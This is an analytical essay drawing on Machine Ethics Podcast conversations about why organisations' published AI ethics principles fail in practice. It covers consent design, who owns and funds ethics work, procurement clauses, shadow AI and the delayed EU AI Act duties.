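The gap between principles and practice is the difference between the ethical commitments an organisation publishes and what its teams build. Suppose a company promises in its published principles to use people's data only with their consent, and tells its teams nothing more. The designer of its new app puts a pre-ticked box on the sign-up page, because she takes consent to mean that people had a chance to object. The lawyer who wrote the promise meant that people would actively agree, so the company has broken its principle before the app is released, though nobody meant to.

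Moretti also used consent as her example when she talked with Byford in 2024. She said teams can't read a principle and understand it the way its writer did. She therefore helped put together an ethics framework for an aviation client, with new principles, an explanation of each one, and how-to guides. For the app, the explanation might say that people must be able to refuse and still use the service. The guide would tell the designer to leave the consent box unticked and to check what happens when somebody changes their mind.

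The UK government is trying to close the same gap with its Data and AI Ethics Framework of December 2025, which comes with a self-assessment tool. A team will find it harder to ignore a question it has to answer than a principle on a website. But a team that assesses itself also has a deadline to meet, so how well the tool works depends largely on whether anyone outside the team reads the answers.

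Even good instructions may not settle what to do when two principles conflict. For example, a bank that promises both privacy and explainability might be unable to fully explain a refused loan without revealing something about its other customers. In a discussion with Byford about company principles, Semler asked whether firms would bring in people who work on ethics to settle what the words mean, and what happens when they clash with each other or with business goals. Someone also needs the authority to make that decision, and most companies have not given anyone that job.

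### Who owns ethics, and who pays for it

Moretti told Byford that most organisations have no ethics team because they don't know where to put one. It could belong to cyber-security, legal or design. Companies allocate money by department, so work without a department has no budget, and people panic about who will fund it. If somebody finds the money, the company often doesn't know whether to hire a philosopher or a designer, or how to tell if either is any good. Moretti said "there's a lot of snake oil" on the market. Companies rely on personal recommendations, and she would like to see a directory of practitioners that lists their experience.

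These problems help explain why companies end up with principles and little else. A manager who can't judge expertise can still check that a document was delivered. Moretti said her clients mainly expect a set of principles from ethics work. She has to ask them who will put the principles into practice and who will be accountable for them over time.

Byford didn't dispute any of this, but added that a company may know it needs help without knowing what the result should look like, and will want assurance that it isn't paying for "fluff". He has also given more thought to ownership than his brief replies to Moretti suggest. In *95. Responsible AI strategy with Olivia Gambelin*, Byford and Gambelin (2024) discussed who should be responsible for the strategy, which he called a perennial question. Gambelin founded Ethical Intelligence, a network of responsible AI practitioners, and had just published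 a book on the subject.

Byford wondered if quality assurance (QA) could be "the harbinger of the metrics" in a company without an ethics team. QA staff test a product against its requirements before release. They could check that the consent box starts empty and that the app stops using someone's data when they withdraw consent. The idea is attractive because many companies already employ QA staff to find problems. But testers can only test what somebody has written down, and they usually do so when the product is nearly finished. Byford argues more broadly for asking ethical questions much earlier.

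Gambelin thought everyone had a role, but that the ethics strategy should belong to whoever runs the company's AI strategy, such as a chief AI officer or chief technical officer. That person has a budget and can delay a release. They may also have promised the board a quick launch, which would make it harder for them to judge fairly whether to delay it. Still, Miklian and Hoelscher's survey supports her view that leaders hold the power, since most of the developers surveyed saw their boss's personal beliefs in their products. A QA department alone is unlikely to outweigh that influence.

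In the podcast episode *81. The state of AI Ethics with Alice Thwaite*, Byford and Thwaite (2023) continued a disagreement from LinkedIn about whether companies need their own ethicists. The transcript has no speaker labels, but the context makes it fairly clear who took which side. Byford said a small start-up would struggle to pay for a dedicated ethicist, so it should hire outside help or educate its team. "We don't need ethicists everywhere," he said. He wanted all staff to have a basic grasp of ethics, and companies to share their research where it could do some social good.

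Thwaite said a technology company approaching 30 employees should have at least a part-time ethicist. She pointed out that start-ups often hire a user-experience designer among their first ten people. An outside consultant may run a workshop and never see the results, whereas an employee can keep pressing for change. She agreed that staff need education, but thought somebody had to lead it.

Byford is right about the start-up's budget, but educating staff is only part of the solution. It would help the designer in the ticked-box case, who misunderstood the principle, but the engineer in the flood-insurance case already understood the problem and couldn't get his client or his manager to act on it.

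Outside consultants gain when companies decide they need ethics advice. Gambelin argued that they are neutral because they aren't after a promotion or a bigger team. That frees them from some office politics, but they still depend on the client to hire them again. Byford agreed that outside consultants were "extremely useful", and in his closing remarks he pointed listeners to Gambelin's services and his own. He did not reply to the charge of self-interest. In his favour, he advises companies to educate their own staff, which could reduce their need for him, though he also sells workshops.

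### Selling ethics to a company

Companies that aren't required to do ethics work will only do it if they want to. Moretti usually starts working with a company through one enthusiastic employee, and spends her first day finding out whether that person has allies there. Often there are two or three, or none. She then asks why the company is interested in ethics. Some companies want to avoid a scandal or a fine, and others hope to come up with something new.

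Gambelin divides the work in much the same way and uses privacy as her example. A company thinking about risk asks how to stop customers' data from leaking, while one thinking about innovation asks how to design for privacy from the start and perhaps offer customers something rivals don't. When Byford asked if a firm could do both at once, Gambelin said it could, and that a mature company would.

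Thwaite also made a financial argument. She said that if better governance lets a company sell a product for eight years instead of two or three, the return on investment might improve by something like 400%. A product that costs £1 million to build and brings in £500,000 a year would only cover its cost over two years, but would bring in £4 million over eight. That is four times the income, an increase of 300% rather than 400%. The argument depends on the ethics work keeping the product on sale, and on sales not falling as it ages. She gave no example where anyone had measured this.

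At the end of the episode, Byford called it "a really good message" that ethics could be part of a company's innovation strategy, set the company apart from competitors and bring in money, and that the product would not "blow up in your face". Companies may well listen to this argument sooner than to a lecture. But a company persuaded by profit has no reason to continue when the ethical choice costs more, as it sometimes will.

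Byford seems to know this. A year later he complained to Gambelin that user-experience design, which was supposed to make things better for people, had been "co-opted a little bit into the capitalist machine". A designer can use the same knowledge of habits to help people or to exploit them. He asked whether her process could be co-opted too. She admitted that any process could, but said manipulative products eventually fail, citing Facebook's decline among young people. Meta reported around three billion monthly Facebook users at the end of 2023, so that failure may take a long time. She left it to regulators and campaigners to deal with people who have bad intentions.

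The two also differed over what to call the work. Gambelin sees responsible AI as good business practice, which a company can adopt without addressing ethics. She finds this useful with clients who are stuck on a moral dilemma, since she can set up the basic processes and return to the dilemma later. Byford sees responsible AI as part of AI ethics, and suspects the term caught on because people are "allergic to the word ethics". The more palatable name may help consultants win clients, but it also makes it easier for a company to buy the processes and never return to the dilemma.

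By 2026 Byford had lost much of his confidence in the sales pitch. In *112. Safe and Moral AI with Rebecca Raper* (Byford and Raper, 2026), Raper, a robotics lecturer at Cranfield University, worried that economic aims had pushed AI ethics aside. Byford said he had thought of writing an article called something like "AI ethics is dead and capitalism killed it", though he admitted that the title was clickbait and that he hadn't written it. He agreed that people were sidelining the issues because of the money already spent and the rewards they still hoped for. He also thought the harms of large-scale AI might now outweigh the benefits, especially for people who don't profit from it.

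This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ethics is a selling point. If ethics set companies apart, the firms that took it seriously should have gained during the boom, and their rivals should have copied them. Byford's conversation with Gambelin contains part of an explanation. AI ethics, he said, had mostly been about how to make AI products. Then a couple of big companies released generative AI, it felt as if everyone had "sidestepped responsible AI", and clients began asking how to use systems they had no part in making. A company in that position can't choose the training data or redesign the model, but it can still choose what to buy and on what terms.

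### The power of the purchase

Byford's most practical remedy is procurement, or how an organisation chooses and contracts its suppliers. "I feel like there's so much power in just the purchase," he told Moretti, after she described what her aviation client had done.

When the client's procurement team wanted to update its contracts, Moretti helped write paragraphs asking suppliers to share their ethics frameworks, so that the client could see if they matched its own. A supplier without a framework had to follow the client's framework, standards and guidelines. This arrangement gets around several of the problems above, because procurement already has a budget and a manager, and suppliers have to read a contract but not a list of principles. Byford said afterwards that it put the two organisations on a "level playing field", and that such terms might be a basic requirement for working with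 AI.

Moretti also thinks that when a software supplier adds an AI plug-in, customers should ask questions before switching it on. They should find out what data it collects, where the data goes, whether the supplier trains a model on it, and what they get in return. Byford also asked about hidden labour, such as whether the supplier is paying people in Kenya to train the system, and what else the supplier isn't showing.

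He and Thwaite had discussed this case the year before, when she spoke of Kenyan workers paid $2 an hour for work on ChatGPT. She said an ethicist should object and then work out what decent conditions would be, such as doubling the pay at once, providing mental health support, and planning to bring the work in-house within nine months. Byford raised an earlier question, whether it was feasible at all to employ people to look at "the worst stuff that humans can throw at them". He had once worked on adding ethics to a data-science pipeline, and thought a team should decide whether a project was worth doing before spending money on doing it well.

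A buyer following Thwaite's approach could require a minimum wage, counselling and limits on hours, and ask for proof, while one following Byford's might decide that no wage makes the work acceptable and look for another product. Byford didn't tell Moretti which answers from a supplier he would accept. Without such a standard, a buyer may ask about Kenya, learn from an honest reply that conditions are dismal, and still sign the contract.

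Some customers also have little bargaining power. An airline that spends millions with a small software firm can insist on its own terms, but a charity with 12 subscriptions to a leading chatbot has to accept the supplier's terms or go without. Most buyers have the least influence over the big companies that, on Byford's account, caused responsible AI to be sidestepped. Gambelin was more hopeful that companies adopting AI would demand better technology from their vendors, and that enough demand would change what vendors build. That could happen if many customers asked for the same things, which would be easier if they shared their contract terms.

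Purchasing power can also work against the public. In the flood-insurance case, the client used hers to overrule a supplier's engineer who had better principles.

The clauses may also only move the gap to the supplier. A supplier that signs up to an airline's principle of consent still has to explain it to its own designers, who can still tick the consent box in advance. To prevent that, the airline would need to inspect the product and be able to withhold payment. Moretti had written the clauses and seen them used, but she didn't say whether any supplier had changed a product as a result.

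Some AI use, known as shadow AI, never goes through procurement. For example, an employee might paste a customer's complaint into a free chatbot without any contract that the company knows about. Shadow AI was among the topics Byford and Rudolph (2024) discussed in *96. 2024 in review with Karin Rudolph and Ben Byford*, and it came up again in episode 119, which Byford published on 1 December 2026. The summary of that episode also lists responsible AI policies, but doesn't give his opinion of them. Better contracts won't prevent this kind of use. The company would need to offer an approved tool that is about as convenient and tell employees what they may put into it, so Byford's call to educate staff makes more sense here than better contracts.

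### From clearer law to tougher enforcement

Byford also sees legislation as a remedy. In 2024 he told Moretti that more of it was coming and "hopefully it'll make it simpler", because companies would know what they had to do and could set up structures to help people do it. Moretti thought the European Union's AI Act was becoming the baseline for ethics written into law, and noted that it also applies to organisations outside Europe. A few months later, Byford described the Act to Gambelin as requiring companies to show what they have done and be held accountable for it. He often points out that people with the best intentions can still do this badly if they haven't considered everything that goes into an AI product.

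The hope was reasonable, because a manager who could never get a budget for "fairness" might get one for a legal duty with a deadline. The Act sets out such duties for high-risk systems, including those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The duties include managing risks, keeping records and providing for human oversight.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. It came into force on 27 July, less than a week before the first of those duties was due to apply. Companies that had already hired staff and rewritten their processes had prepared earlier than they needed to, and competitors that had done nothing gained more than a year. The early work isn't wasted, because the duties are still coming, but managers will find it harder to get money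 to prepare for the next new law.

This kind of uncertainty was already a topic in May 2025, when Byford recorded a live panel at a conference in Bristol, according to the Machine Ethics Podcast. By the time the law changed, his own emphasis had changed too. In *107. 2025 wrap up with Lisa Talia Moretti & Ben Byford*, recorded in January, Byford and Moretti (2026) discussed Grok, the AI system built into the social network X. People were using it to turn ordinary photographs, including photographs of children, into sexual images. Moretti argued that this was already illegal and that regulators were failing to act. She said governments clearly could do something, since Italy had once blocked ChatGPT over data protection.

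Byford suggested that a government could bar Grok and leave the rest of X alone. He wanted companies "penalised in a proportionate manner", and hoped that 2026 would bring "more fines, more legal action". A £1 million fine could close a business with £2 million in annual sales, but a company with annual sales of £50 billion makes that much in sales in about ten minutes. Moretti said in 2024 that the size of data-protection fines frightened many of her clients. If fines frighten only smaller firms, the law does little to deter the large companies, where Byford thinks the problem is worst.

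After a public scandal, the EU banned AI "nudification" apps, effective 2 December 2026. The same amendment delayed the high-risk duties, which are more general and would have made companies examine their systems in advance. The ban is much closer to what Byford asked for in January than to what he hoped for in 2024.

Byford has never much trusted companies to police themselves. In 2023 he told Thwaite that legislation exists partly because "runaway capitalism" doesn't account for the rights people want to keep. In *84. Review of 2023 with Karin Rudolph* (2024), Byford and Rudolph, who runs a Bristol consultancy that trains start-ups in ethics, discussed the voluntary promises that AI companies had offered in place of regulation. One speaker, apparently Rudolph, called such promises "complete nonsense" because a company can make one and then break it.

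Byford, whose consultancy helps organisations make decisions about AI, now has doubts about the alternatives as well. After the Raper interview he said he found the talk of governance and guardrails, the limits that companies put on what a system will do, "strange and sort of abstract". He felt that people were offering these as solutions while "not actually dealing with the problem head-on", though he called this a personal feeling. He would rather companies began by admitting what current systems are good and bad at, used them where they are practical, and put much stronger safety controls on them elsewhere. For a company choosing a chatbot, that would mean testing it on the actual job before drafting contract terms.
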